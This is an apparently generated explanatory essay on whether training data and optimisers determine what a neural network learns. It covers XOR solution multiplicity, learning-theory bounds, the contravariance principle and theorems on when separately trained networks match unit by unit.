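# When a rich training environment and a good optimiser determine the solution, and why suboptimal solutions vary

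## What does it mean to say that training determines the solution?

In machine learning, engineers make a computer program by scoring its performance on examples and letting an automatic procedure adjust it until the score is good. The product is a trained system, or model. Since nobody wrote its rules, nobody can explain its behaviour by reading them, and people often look to its training for an explanation. They reason that the task allowed only certain good solutions and the procedure is good at finding good solutions, so the system must have become one of them. Biologists reason in much the same way about fins, and economists about profit-seeking firms. The inference is sound only if the task excluded the alternatives and the procedure worked, and either assumption can be false.

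### The parts of a training run

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called *weights*. Its inputs are numbers, such as the brightness of each dot in a photograph. Simple units called neurons multiply these numbers by weights, add up the results and pass the total on. The numbers that come out represent an answer, and changing the weights changes that answer.

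The *loss* is a number that measures how wrong those answers are, so lower is better. For systems that act in a game or simulated world, engineers more often use the term *reward*, which is the same idea with the sign reversed. The *training environment* consists of the data, tasks, simulated worlds and rewards that supply this training signal.

The *optimiser* is the procedure that changes the weights to lower the loss. The usual one, gradient descent, works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. The update is new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss). This search can go wrong. *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains that most loss functions in the field have no exact solution on paper. It lists local minima,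 which are valleys in the loss other than the deepest one, among the obstacles to a numerical search.

Training normally starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. The *seed* is the number that fixes these random choices, so runs that differ only in seed are repeats of one experiment. If the repeats reach different solutions, something other than the environment caused the difference. If they reach the same solution, the environment may be the reason, but the reason could instead be the design or the optimiser, which the repeats also share.

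### Four ways of being the same

Whether two repeats "come out the same" depends on where one looks. There are four levels:

1. behaviour on the training inputs;
2. behaviour on new inputs;
3. internal representations, meaning the pattern of activity that each input produces inside the network;
4. weights.

Two neurons are enough to pull these apart. Take a task with two inputs, x and y, each of them 0 or 1. The right answer is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match (logicians call this "exclusive or", or XOR). Let each neuron pass on its total if the total is positive and pass on zero otherwise, and write pos( ) for that rule. Here are two networks that solve the task:

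- Network A: pos(x − y) + pos(y − x)
- Network B: pos(x + y) − 2 × pos(x + y − 1)

| Inputs | Right answer | A: the two neurons | A: output | B: the two neurons | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 2, 1 | 0 |
| ½, ½ | not in training | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |

Both networks are perfect on the four training inputs, so no loss computed from those inputs can separate them. But they give opposite answers on the new input in the last row. They also work differently inside: network A has the same internal response to "0, 0" and "1, 1" but different responses to "0, 1" and "1, 0", while network B has the same response to "0, 1" and "1, 0" but different responses to "0, 0" and "1, 1".

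Gradient descent produces this kind of difference on its own. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained two-neuron networks on XOR from random starting weights and obtained six distinct solutions. The six fall into two families that compute different functions, and the internal representations of one family are almost uncorrelated with those of the other.

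Networks can also compute the same function but differ internally. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the weight changes that leave a network's function unchanged. Examples include swapping two neurons along with their connections and, for neurons like those above, doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones. The resulting differences are mostly superficial, but some are more substantial. If Network A gains a third neuron whose outgoing weight is zero, its output stays the same for every input, but its internal activity has an extra component. Theiss and colleagues copied and amplified such idle neurons to build networks that compute exactly the same function with nearly uncorrelated representations.

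Agreement at one level is therefore weak evidence of agreement at the others. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) points out that if two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference, but similar outputs don't show whether the representations are similar. Even high agreement in outputs may only mean that the test inputs were easy. Whether two representations count as the same also depends on the measure. Nearly every measure ignores the order of the neurons, and many also treat two patterns of activity as equal if one is a rotation of the other, so two networks can match on one measure but not on a stricter one.

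*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) shows how to measure the levels separately. The team trained 50 recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and feed their own activity back in, from different random starts on each of four tasks. Training stopped once a network's loss fell below a threshold set for the task, so all 50 were about equally good at what they had practised. The team then measured how much the networks differed, which it calls *degeneracy*. In one task the network receives two pulses, 5 to 20 time steps apart, and must report which was larger. To measure differences in behaviour, the researchers doubled the gap and recorded how much the networks' losses varied. They also compared how the networks' internal activity unfolded over time, and measured the distance between two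 networks' weights after reordering the neurons to make the weights match as closely as possible. Huang and Rajan (2026), in a piece with the same title, compare such networks to a class of students who all get the right answer, some by algebra, some by geometry, and some by having memorised a pattern. A new problem would reveal which students had memorised the pattern, but it might not distinguish those who used algebra from those who used geometry.

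### The argument, and the ways it can fail

With these terms the argument takes three lines:

1. The training environment rules out all but a few good solutions.
2. The optimiser reaches a good solution.
3. So the environment predicts the result.

"Good" here means a loss below some stated level, and the *solution set* is the set of all systems of a given kind whose loss is below that level. The first step is the claim that this set is small, or at least that its members are alike in the respect one wants to predict. The second step is the claim that training produces a system in this set.

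The XOR example fails at the first step. Its four training inputs leave both A and B in the solution set, so the network's answer to "½, ½" is *underdetermined*, because systems with equally good training scores can differ on it. Adding a million more copies of the same four examples would change nothing, but adding the single example "½, ½" with the answer 0 would eliminate B. An environment is *rich* in this sense when it is varied enough that systems which differ in a way we care about get different scores, and a large quantity of data does not guarantee that.

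The two steps can fail separately or together:

| | The optimiser reaches a good solution | The optimiser stops short |
|---|---|---|
| The environment rules out all but a few good solutions | Expert solvers fill in a sudoku that has one valid answer. Their grids are identical. | Beginners attempt the same sudoku and give up. Their grids have different gaps and different mistakes. |
| The environment leaves many good solutions | Skilled cooks each make "a nice dinner for four". Every dinner is good, and the dishes are different. | Novice cooks get the same request. The dishes are different, and so is whatever went wrong with them. |

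If only the first step fails, we can still predict the score from the environment, but not which solution the system will find. If only the second fails, the system has not reached the solution that the environment specifies, so predicting the actual result requires knowing where training started, how the optimiser moves and when it stopped. If both fail, even the score is hard to predict.

If a step in the argument fails, the conclusion loses its support, but the results may still agree. Beginners at sudoku, for example, could all choose the same tempting wrong digit. Similarly, an optimiser can have an *inductive bias*, a consistent tendency towards one of several equally good solutions. Repeated runs will then agree even though the environment did not make them agree. How much the details and order of training affect the outcome, which researchers call path dependence, has to be determined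 by experiment.

People sometimes state the conclusion without all of its conditions. *The "it" in AI models is the dataset* (jbetker, 2023), written after almost a year of training image and text generators at OpenAI, claims that a model's behaviour depends only on its dataset, not on its architecture or optimiser. The evidence was that image generators of quite different designs produced the same images after training on the same data for long enough. The post does assume enough weights and training time, which is an informal version of the second step, but it omits the first. The evidence also covers only the generators' outputs, so it doesn't show whether they work the same way internally.

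### Simon's ant and Simon's bridge

The argument is older than modern neural networks. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence research, made it in lectures in 1968 and published them the next year as *The Sciences of the Artificial*. The third edition (Simon, 1996) describes any designed or adapted thing as a meeting point between an inner environment (what it consists of and how it is organised) and an outer one (its surroundings). If the thing is well adapted, we can often predict what it is like or what it will do from the outer environment alone. In Simon's words, "The behavior takes on the shape of the task environment." Someone who looks at a snowy landscape can guess that the animals there are white while knowing little about their biology. An economist who knows only that a firm maximises profit can often predict how a new sales tax will change its prices.

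The ant comes from *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of the same book. An ant crosses a beach toward its nest, angling up slopes and going around pebbles, and its path is irregular and hard to describe. Simon argues that this complexity comes from the beach rather than the ant. Another small creature with its home in the same place might follow a very similar path, and so might an ant-sized machine with a few rules about slopes and obstacles, however different it was inside. Simon offered this as a hypothesis to test, then proposed the same of human beings, provided that a person's memory counted as part of the environment. This is a large qualification, since much of what makes one thinker differ from another is in memory.

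The bridge example shows when the prediction fails. Under ordinary traffic, driving over a bridge reveals only a fairly smooth, level surface, but overloading it reveals the properties of its materials. Simon says that the inner make-up of an electric motor likewise begins to "show through" when the motor has to reverse faster than it can. The parallel with training is close but not exact. A *suboptimal solution* is a trained system whose loss is clearly above the lowest that systems of its kind could reach, whereas an overloaded bridge may already be as strong as any bridge of its kind could be. In both cases, the task no longer accounts for the behaviour, so one has to look inside the system or at how it came to be.

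Similar solutions also recur in evolution. Octopuses and vertebrates both have camera-like eyes with a lens and a retina, though biologists still argue over how independently the two arose. Swimming fins have appeared in several separate lineages. The usual explanation is that the physics of light and water allows few good ways to see and swim.

*Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021) uses the case of fins to argue for a stronger claim than Simon's. Simon expected adapted systems to behave alike but accepted that their internal workings could differ, as those of birds and aeroplanes do. Cao and Yamins want to explain the internal workings, in particular why the brain's visual system has the response properties it has. They picture a landscape in which each point is one setting of a system's parameters and height is performance on the task. If the landscape has a single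 peak and every fairly good solution lies near it, then anything that performs the task had to have roughly the features of the solutions near that peak. If it has many scattered peaks, the features of the system we observe are mostly an accident of history.

Observation alone may not reveal which landscape we are in. Cao and Yamins allow that a structure can be universal in nature because it happened to be the only one of several workable solutions to arise, and descendants inherited it. They also allow that evolution and training both stop short of the optimum at times. They expect a single peak in some cases because of what they call the contravariance principle, the claim that harder tasks have smaller and less dispersed solution sets. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported on a related and disputed idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that very different large models today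 are converging on one shared internal picture of the world. Both proposals extend the argument from a system's behaviour to its internal workings, but the XOR networks have already shown that a perfect score can leave much about those workings undetermined.

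## Why does a demanding task leave fewer good solutions?

A neural network can tell a square from a triangle on a plain grey background in many ways. It could respond to the number of corners, the area of the shape, or the brightness at one well-chosen spot. These shortcuts fail when the network must sort photographs into a thousand kinds of object, because a dog must get the same label whether it is near or far, in sun or in shade, and a wolf in the same pose must get a different one. Fewer networks can therefore do this task. Cao and Yamins use a contrast of this kind to argue for the contravariance principle, that harder tasks have smaller solution sets.

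In their definition, task A is harder than task B if every system that solves A also solves B, so A cannot have more solutions than B. Adding a demand to a task can remove solutions but cannot add any.

Cao and Yamins think object recognition is plausibly hard enough to force a particular design. Vision researchers tried many designs that failed before they found one that worked, and it resembled the one evolution had reached. When researchers train networks only to label pictures, the activity in the inner layers predicts the activity of neurons in the primate visual system at least as well as models fitted directly to the neural recordings. This match would be a strange coincidence if many different designs could recognise objects. But the task alone doesn't explain the match. The networks were convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small filters across the whole image, and Cao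 and Yamins count this architecture as a separate constraint.

The principle goes against experimental neuroscience's habit of studying the simplest version of a task first. A simple task may have so many different solutions that a network's success at it reveals little about the brain. Cao and Yamins therefore recommend starting with the demanding real-world task, even if the networks score lower on it.

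### Four evolutionary histories

Cao and Yamins distinguish four ways in which evolution can arrive at the solutions that biologists observe:

| Scenario | Kinds of solution that would work | What evolution produced | Reason to expect a trained network to resemble the brain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | One, with a single evolutionary path to it | That one, once | Yes |
| Convergent | One | That one, in several distant lineages | Yes |
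| Contingent | Several | Only one of them | No |
| Multiple | Several | More than one | No |

The unique and contingent scenarios are hard to tell apart because biologists find only one kind of solution in both. Cao and Yamins list several ways a contingent solution could become universal. Selection may have been weak, and random drift decided the outcome. A lineage may have lacked the genes to reach the alternatives, or its development may have been too rigid. Where evolution stopped short of the optimum, Cao and Yamins hope, but do not show, that a model with a realistic learning rule and realistic starting points would fail in the same ways as the animal.

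Researchers can rerun training, unlike evolution, and some reruns look like the multiple scenario. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that the same task and loss produced several different internal structures, although one feature, a fairly independent group of neurons behind one of the rhythms, largely persisted from run to run. Biology has similar cases. In *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, Paclet and Duprat (2026) describe a 2004 study in which researchers screened twenty million versions of a small rhythm-producing circuit in crustaceans. They found that versions whose connection strengths differed up to a hundredfold could produce the same rhythm.

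Reruns can also mislead, because separately trained networks can agree even when a task has other solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) reports that on many simple neuroscience tasks, such networks collapse to practically the same minimal solution. In one decision-making task, a large population of networks occupied only a small part of the range of solutions compatible with brain recordings. The networks agree because of an inductive bias towards simple solutions, so this is the contingent scenario again, with the training procedure in place of evolutionary history. To rule out this explanation, a researcher has to search deliberately for other solutions or find a way to count them.

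### Counting the functions that fit

Suppose a network has to learn which settings of four switches light a lamp. The four switches together have 16 possible settings. A function here is a complete list of answers, with a yes or no for each setting. There are 2^16 = 65,536 such functions, and exactly one of them gives the right answer for every setting.

A training environment is richer when it covers more of the possible settings. Each new setting halves the number of functions that fit the training data, because half of the remaining functions give the wrong answer for it. If the data contain only 8 of the 16 settings, 256 functions fit perfectly, however long training runs. If they contain 12, 16 functions fit, and if they contain all 16, only one does.

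For any setting missing from the data, 128 of the 256 functions that fit the data output yes and 128 output no. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (Nilsson, 1998) gives the general form of this example and concludes that a learner with no preference among the functions that fit can only memorise. To generalise, it needs an inductive bias, which can either exclude some functions from the start or favour some of those that fit, such as the simplest.

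A restriction of this kind can rule out most of the functions that fit the training data. One of Nilsson's cases has three yes/no inputs, which gives 8 possible settings and 256 functions. The training data contain six of the settings, so four functions fit. *Linearly separable* functions give each input a weight, add up the weights of the inputs that are on, and answer yes if the total passes a threshold. If the learner considers only these functions, just one fits the data.

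A majority vote shows how that can happen. Suppose the data show that the lamp stays dark when exactly one of three switches is on and lights when exactly two are on. These six settings leave out only "all off" and "all on". Since turning on a second switch always takes the total past the threshold, every switch must have a positive weight. The total is then even higher with all three switches on, so the lamp must light, and even lower with all three off, so it must stay dark. The six examples therefore determine all eight answers, but only under the assumption about weights. If the real panel works some other way, the two extra answers may be wrong.

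### How many bad functions survive a random sample?

Training data seldom include every possible input. Learning theorists usually treat them as a random sample, and a standard result limits how many bad functions such a sample can leave. Let H be the set of functions under consideration, |H| the number of functions in it, and e an error rate. Take any function that is wrong on more than a fraction e of inputs. Its chance of getting one random example right is less than 1 − e, and its chance of getting m independent examples right is less than (1 − e)^m. There are at most |H| such functions, so:

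expected number of bad functions that survive ≤ |H| × (1 − e)^m

Suppose H contains 2^20 (about a million) functions, and "bad" means wrong more than 10% of the time. After 100 examples the limit is about 28, so some bad functions may well remain. After 200 examples it is about 0.0007, so the chance that any remain is less than one in a thousand.

Each bad function has only a tiny chance of fitting all the examples, but the bound multiplies that chance by |H| because the more functions there are to choose from, the more likely it is that a bad one fits by luck. Schapire and Xi (2008) prove the bound in *COS 511*, the notes of a Princeton course, and then examine a tempting argument that leaves |H| out. The argument fails because the learner chooses its function after seeing the examples. Similarly, if a thousand people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, someone will probably get all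 ten right, and picking out that person afterwards doesn't make the guess any less lucky.

By the same formula, the chance of ending up with a bad function is at most d if the number of examples m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/d)) / e. The size of H matters little because it enters only through its logarithm. At e = 0.1, doubling the number of functions adds about seven examples. Excluding functions that are rarely wrong takes far more. With a million functions and d = 0.01, about 185 examples are enough to exclude functions that are wrong 10% of the time, but for functions that are wrong on one input in 10,000, the formula gives about 185,000. So if an environment seldom tests a behaviour, it takes a lot of data to exclude functions that get that behaviour wrong.

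For large networks, the bound in this form is nearly useless. A network with a billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, has up to 2^(16 billion) versions, so the formula would require more than 100 billion examples to guarantee 90% accuracy. Schapire and Xi call the bound very loose as a quantity, though they think it captures the right general relationship. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, explains how to adapt it. Before seeing the data, one divides a total of 1 among all the functions, giving simpler functions larger shares. The guarantee for each function then depends on its share, not on the number of functions, so even a network with billions of weights can get a useful guarantee if it compresses to a small enough file. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) proves a related bound for language models, using the length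 of a code that describes the model instead of the number of functions. These bounds give less support to the idea that the environment determines the solution, because the data may leave any number of complicated bad functions in the solution set, and the guarantee is strong only if training produces a simple function.

These bounds apply only to inputs from the same source as the training data. On the panel with four switches, a function could be right on 8 of the settings and wrong on the other 8. If training draws only on the first 8, the error rate used in the bound is zero for this function, and no number of training examples will eliminate the function.

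### Does coverage have to be complete?

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, tested how much of a space of tasks training has to cover. They used transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. Each transformer received a series of worked examples that followed a hidden rule, and had to predict the next answer. The rule was a weighted sum of ten numbers, with different weights in each series. Each rule corresponds to a point on a sphere in ten dimensions, with similar rules close together. The team trained twelve transformers, each on rules from a cap around one pole of the sphere. The narrowest cap extended 15 degrees from the pole, and the widest extended 180 degrees, covering the whole sphere.

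With caps narrower than about 120 degrees, the transformers did well on new rules inside the cap and worse on rules outside it. With wider caps, they did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole. When the researchers added noise to the answers, this shift came at about 135 degrees. In a further experiment with 480 transformers, the researchers also varied the number of different rules in training, from 4 to 2,048. With too few rules, a transformer fitted the training data but failed on new rules even inside the cap. With many rules from a narrow cap, it succeeded inside the cap but failed outside. It succeeded on the whole sphere only when trained on enough rules from a wide cap.

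So coverage can be incomplete. The gap was small, though, since a cap of 120 degrees in ten dimensions contains about 94% of the sphere's surface. The environment alone doesn't explain how the transformers generalised beyond the cap. Goddard and colleagues point out that the best possible predictor for rules from a cap would assume that every rule comes from there, and so would fail on rules from elsewhere. If anything, a specialist would have had a lower training loss. An inductive bias in the transformers' design or in the optimiser must have made them generalists, much as the assumption about weights supplied the last two answers in the majority vote.

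### Problems with the definition

A harder task has fewer good solutions by definition, whatever the task is, so the principle has almost no content. Cao and Yamins call it a tautology and defend it for the experimental advice they draw from it. The claim that a real task, such as object recognition, is constraining enough to leave only similar solutions could be false and needs evidence. How difficult people find a task is a poor guide to how few solutions it has. A child can solve a sudoku with one blank square, which has exactly one solution, while writing a good novel is very hard and has countless solutions.

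Many pairs of tasks also have no ranking under this definition. If we number the settings of the four switches from 1 to 16, getting settings 1 to 12 right is harder than getting settings 1 to 8 right, since any function that does the first also does the second. Getting settings 5 to 16 right is not harder than getting settings 1 to 8 right, because a function can do it and still get setting 1 wrong. Yet only 16 functions get settings 5 to 16 right, compared with 256 for settings 1 to 8. Even the contrast between photographs and simple shapes fits the definition only loosely. A network that sorts photographs into a thousand kinds may have no output for "triangle", so it wouldn't solve the shape task until someone retrained its last layer.

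Ranking tasks by their number of solutions would remove the gaps, but it would also make the principle circular, because harder tasks would have fewer solutions by definition. To be informative, the principle needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the number of solutions. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) acknowledge in *Contravariance Theory* that the original argument defined neither difficulty nor the size of the solution set mathematically. They prove theorems using their own measure of difficulty, which is based on how many nonlinear units the task forces a layer of the network to use.

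Yamins and Nayebi also state the principle for "a fixed architecture size", but in practice engineers tend to use bigger networks for harder tasks. The harder task removes solutions while the bigger network adds some, and the definition doesn't determine which effect is larger. Cao and Yamins suggest that the approach works best with networks just large enough for the task, and mention the fruit fly, in which a small and apparently near-optimal circuit controls navigation.

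The standard for success also has to be the same for both tasks. Suppose a network needs to get only 80% of the labels right to solve the photograph task, but can't make any mistakes on the shape task. A network could then solve the harder photograph task and fail the easier shape task, so the solutions to the harder task would no longer be a subset of the solutions to the easier one.

Finally, a smaller set of solutions is not necessarily less spread out. An extra demand cannot increase the distance between the two most different solutions, but it can remove everything in between and leave two that have little in common. The number of solutions also doesn't show whether they are interchangeable. Paclet and Duprat argue this about the control of movement, citing two versions of a crab stomach circuit that worked alike under normal conditions. One kind of disturbance made them behave differently,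 and another did not.

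## Does having fewer solutions make them alike?

The equation x² = 10,000 has only two solutions, 100 and −100, and they are far apart. Similarly, the few good solutions to a task can be very different from one another.

In *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) studied a network small enough for its solutions to be mapped, with two neurons and four weights. Its activity starts at the point (1, 0) and only has to be at the target, (0, 1), ten time units later. They trained 10,000 such networks from random starting weights and found different kinds of solution. In one, the activity settles near the target. In another, it falls into a loop that passes near the target. In a third, it grows, passes through the target and then fades to zero. Some of these solutions lie on one continuous surface in the space of weights,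 while others lie in separate regions.

That task is very easy, but Cao and Yamins make their claim about hard tasks. Yamins and Nayebi prove that, under certain assumptions, two networks that solve the same hard task must agree almost unit by unit.

### Two standards for a match

As in the XOR example, each unit adds up its weighted inputs, here plus a constant, and applies pos( ) to the total. Suppose a layer of network A has two units with totals u and v, and the two units in the corresponding layer of network B have totals u + v and u − v.

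These layers *match weakly*, because a single linear map (fixed weighted sums, plus constants) converts A's totals into B's for every input without losing information. They do not *match strongly*, because that requires each unit in one network to have a counterpart in the other with the same total, apart from a constant factor. If u measures vertical edges in an image and v measures horizontal ones, network A has a unit for vertical edges and network B has none, although B's layer contains the same information.

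Neuroscientists often compare networks with brains by fitting each recorded neuron with a weighted sum of the network's units. This tests only for a weak match, and critics worry that two systems that work differently could pass. Yamins and Nayebi's first theorem implies that this worry mostly disappears on a hard enough task, because a weak match at two neighbouring layers forces a strong match at the earlier one.

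### Why a linear map cannot hide a kink

The proof depends on the corner at u = 0 in the graph of pos(u), which is flat for negative u and rises for positive u.

Suppose we plot the inputs on a plane, with u on the horizontal axis and v on the vertical axis. Network A computes pos(u) and pos(v), so its kinks lie along the two axes. Network B computes pos(u + v) and pos(u − v), so its kinks lie along the two diagonals through the origin. At u = 1, v = −1, for example, B's first unit is at the point where it switches on, but neither of A's units is at a kink.

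Suppose the next layers also match weakly. Then each total in B's next layer is a weighted sum of totals in A's next layer. A's totals change at a steady rate across the diagonal, so their weighted sums do too, and B's next layer cannot have a kink there. But B's next layer does have a kink there if it gives some weight to the unit that is switching on, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning works in the other direction, because a map that loses no information cannot flatten A's kinks. So the two networks must have their kinks along the same lines. Two linear totals that are zero along the same line are multiples of each other, so B's units must be u and v, up to a constant factor.

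The argument covers only units that the task uses. A unit counts as used if inputs fall arbitrarily close to its kink on both sides and the next layer gives its output nonzero weight. A unit that is always on or always off has no visible kink, and one could remove it or absorb it into the rest of the network. The theorem therefore assumes that inputs are dense around each kink. The four training inputs of the XOR task are isolated points, and isolated points do not determine where a slope changes, so the theorem does not apply to networks that have to agree only on those four.

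Yamins and Nayebi prove the same result for softplus units, whose response curves smoothly instead of having a corner. Their proof uses the curvature in place of the corner.

### How many units have to match?

To say how hard a task is, Yamins and Nayebi count units. For a given layer in a given architecture, m(ε) is the smallest number of used units with which any network can bring the loss down to ε. If two networks match weakly at that layer and at the next one, and network A has a loss of at most ε, then:

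share of A's units that have a partner in B ≥ m(ε) / d

Here d is the number of units in A's layer. Network A must use at least m(ε) of them, or it could not have reached that loss, and each used unit has a kink that needs its own partner in B. Some invented numbers show how the bound behaves:

| Task | Fewest used units, m(ε) | Units in the layer, d | Guaranteed share with a partner |
|---|---|---|---|
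| Easy | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Hard | 80 | 100 | 80% |
| Hard, with a wider network | 80 | 400 | 20% |

The real share may be higher than these minimum values, since a network can use more units than it needs and the extra units will match too. The last row is awkward because people usually use wider networks for harder tasks.

Real networks never match perfectly, so there is also an approximate version. It counts two units as partners if they agree closely enough, and it subtracts a penalty for the errors in the weak match:

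guaranteed share = m(ε) / d − (w × e₁ + e₂)² / (k² × d)

Here e₁ and e₂ are the linear map's errors at the two layers, w is the size of B's weights between the layers, and k is a constant that depends on the family of networks and on how closely the units have to agree. For the hard task with 100 units, if w = 2, e₁ = 0.1, e₂ = 0.2 and k = 0.2, the penalty is 0.04 and the guarantee falls from 80% to 76%. If k is 0.02 instead, the penalty is 4 and the guarantee is useless because it is far below zero. Yamins and Nayebi prove that k is positive but do not calculate it for any actual architecture.

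### From the last layer back to the first

The kink argument assumes that the inner layers of two networks already match weakly, but two networks could solve a task equally well without any such match. A second theorem, which Yamins and Nayebi call zippering, removes the need for this assumption when the networks have no redundant units.

The argument starts at the output, where two networks that solve the same task match almost automatically because they give nearly the same answers. Each network's answer is a weighted sum of the units in the layer before. Since the two sums compute nearly the same function, if neither includes redundant units, then, apart from rare coincidences, the units must be the same. That gives a strong match one layer back. The totals of those units are in turn weighted sums of the units in the layer before them, so the same reasoning applies again, and the match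 extends back through the network layer by layer.

The name comes from a pattern in real networks. Yamins and Nayebi reproduce measurements by Thobani and colleagues, who trained copies of an image classifier from different seeds. The copies were close to a linear match in the totals at each layer. They matched less closely after the pos( ) step, then more closely again in the totals of the next layer, so the gap between them opened and closed all the way up the network. This is roughly what one would expect if the units are in use, because a pos( ) step that had no effect on them would not separate the networks. It does not show that the units match one by one.

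Errors at the output grow as the argument moves back. In the approximate version of zippering, the guaranteed share is

1 − (e² × L² × L² × …) / ((1 − θ)² × d)

where e is the mismatch at the output, θ is the required accuracy of a unit's match (1 is perfect), and there is one factor L² for each step back, L being the most that the step can multiply the error. Suppose that e = 0.01, θ = 0.9, d = 100 and L = 3 at every layer. One layer back, at least 99.9% of the units match. Three layers back the figure is 92.7%, four layers back it is 34%, and five layers back the formula guarantees nothing. Large models have dozens of layers, so for them the guarantee would need a tiny output error or values of L close to 1. Yamins and Nayebi leave these constants uncalculated as well.

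### Are real networks minimal?

The zippering theorem applies to *minimal* networks, in which no unit duplicates the work of others. Trained networks often have far more weights than their task needs, but Yamins and Nayebi argue that the relevant comparison is between m(ε) and the width of a layer, not the total number of weights. They guess that m(ε)/d is often "moderate or high" in practice, partly because language models keep improving as they get larger. This evidence is indirect, because it shows that added capacity helps but not how many units the task requires in any one layer. Measuring that would require narrowing a layer, or removing units from it, until the loss rose. Yamins and Nayebi propose such tests but do not report any. They also speculate that the need to save energy favours minimality in brains, but they have no measurements of it there.

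The theorems show that two networks have the same set of distinct units, but not that they have the same number of copies of each. Some popular measures of representational similarity are sensitive to the number of copies, and Theiss and colleagues used this to make networks with identical outputs look nearly unrelated. Yamins and Nayebi show how to correct for this sensitivity by separating a core that the task requires from the part that copying and rescaling can change.

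Calling these coincidences rare assumes that training does not favour them. Yamins and Nayebi give an example of two small networks that compute exactly the same output from different inner units. Each has 15 adjustable numbers, and the example works only if one particular weight is exactly −1 and two others are exactly 0. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro, which also helped with key steps of the zippering proof, spent several hours finding it. Numbers picked at random would have no chance of matching those values, but training does not pick weights at random and could in principle favour special values. Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason why it should favour the ones for which the theorem fails, but they leave the question open.

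### Where to look in a transformer

In a transformer, the main pathway is a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Attention heads and small networks called MLPs read from it and add their results back. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and MLPs process each position separately.

Yamins and Nayebi show that a weak match can propagate backward along the residual stream, under conditions similar to those for simpler networks, but a strong match need not hold there. Mixing the numbers in an idealised residual stream in any reversible way, and adjusting every component to undo the mixing, would leave the transformer's function unchanged. No single number in the stream therefore has to mean the same thing in two transformers. Hidden units in the MLPs can't be mixed this way because each has its own kink, so the theorem predicts that they will have partners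 in the other transformer. It also predicts that attention heads will match in where they attend and what they output, though not in their internal coordinates.

Kapoor and colleagues compared vision transformers and found little sign of unit-by-unit agreement. According to Yamins and Nayebi, the comparison used the residual stream, where the theory does not predict such agreement. Running the same comparison on MLP units would be a fair test. If that also showed little agreement, either the theory's assumptions do not hold for these models or the models' weak match is too rough for the theorem to be informative.

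### The experiment with 3,400 recurrent networks

The proofs cover networks in which signals pass once from input to output. For recurrent networks Yamins and Nayebi only sketch an extension, but the main experimental test of the contravariance principle used recurrent networks. Huang and colleagues trained 3,400 of them, in 68 conditions with 50 seeds each, on four tasks:

- **Flip-flop memory.** Each of several channels occasionally carries a +1 or a −1, and the network must keep reporting the latest value on every channel.
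- **Delayed discrimination.** The network compares two pulses separated by a gap.
- **Sine wave generation.** The network produces a wave of the requested frequency.
- **Path integration.** The network keeps track of a position from the speed and direction of movement.

The team made tasks harder mostly by adding channels while keeping the network at 128 units. Flip-flop memory, for instance, went from 3 channels to 32. This fits Cao and Yamins's definition of difficulty fairly well, since a network that can handle 32 channels can also handle 3.

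The measures were the ones already described: the spread of losses on longer trials or gaps, differences in how the activity unfolds, and the distance between weights after reordering the neurons. To compare activity, the team fitted each network with a linear rule that predicts its next state from recent states, and measured how far apart two networks' rules remained after the best possible rotation. The team varied four things:

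| Change | Internal dynamics | Weights | Loss on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty that simplifies the weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Harder tasks made the dynamics more alike in all four cases. The same happened in delayed discrimination when the gap was longer, and when the network had to report the size of the difference as well as its sign. It also happened when networks had to predict a chaotic system, and in a check with a more elaborate type of recurrent network. The networks still differed, and on average the distance between two networks was about ten times the distance between two samples of activity from one network.

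### Why did the weights move apart?

Networks can become more alike in how they work while their weights become less alike. Huang and colleagues found that harder tasks pushed the weights further from their random starting values. If two networks' weights move in unrelated directions and each set moves twice as far, they end up twice as far apart, even if the solutions are equivalent.

The team tested this explanation by varying how much the networks changed during training while keeping the task the same. A network can solve some tasks largely with the random features it starts with, or it can reshape those features to suit the task, which is called feature learning. When the team strengthened feature learning, the networks' dynamics became more alike and their weights less alike, as they did with harder tasks. Part of the effect of a harder task may therefore come from stronger feature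 learning, as well as from the solutions the task rules out.

Yamins and Nayebi say their theory predicts the combination of similar dynamics and dissimilar weights, because many settings of the weights can carry out the same computation through reordering, rescaling and redundant units. Reordering cannot be the explanation here, because the weight measure already undoes it. If every unit in one network matched a unit in the other, and the activity varied in all 128 dimensions, the reordered weights would also have to agree, apart from their signs. Since they drifted apart, either much of the network was redundant or the units did not match one by one. The dynamics measure cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because it ignores rotations. For example, it would rate a network with units u and v as similar to one whose units are equal mixtures of the two.

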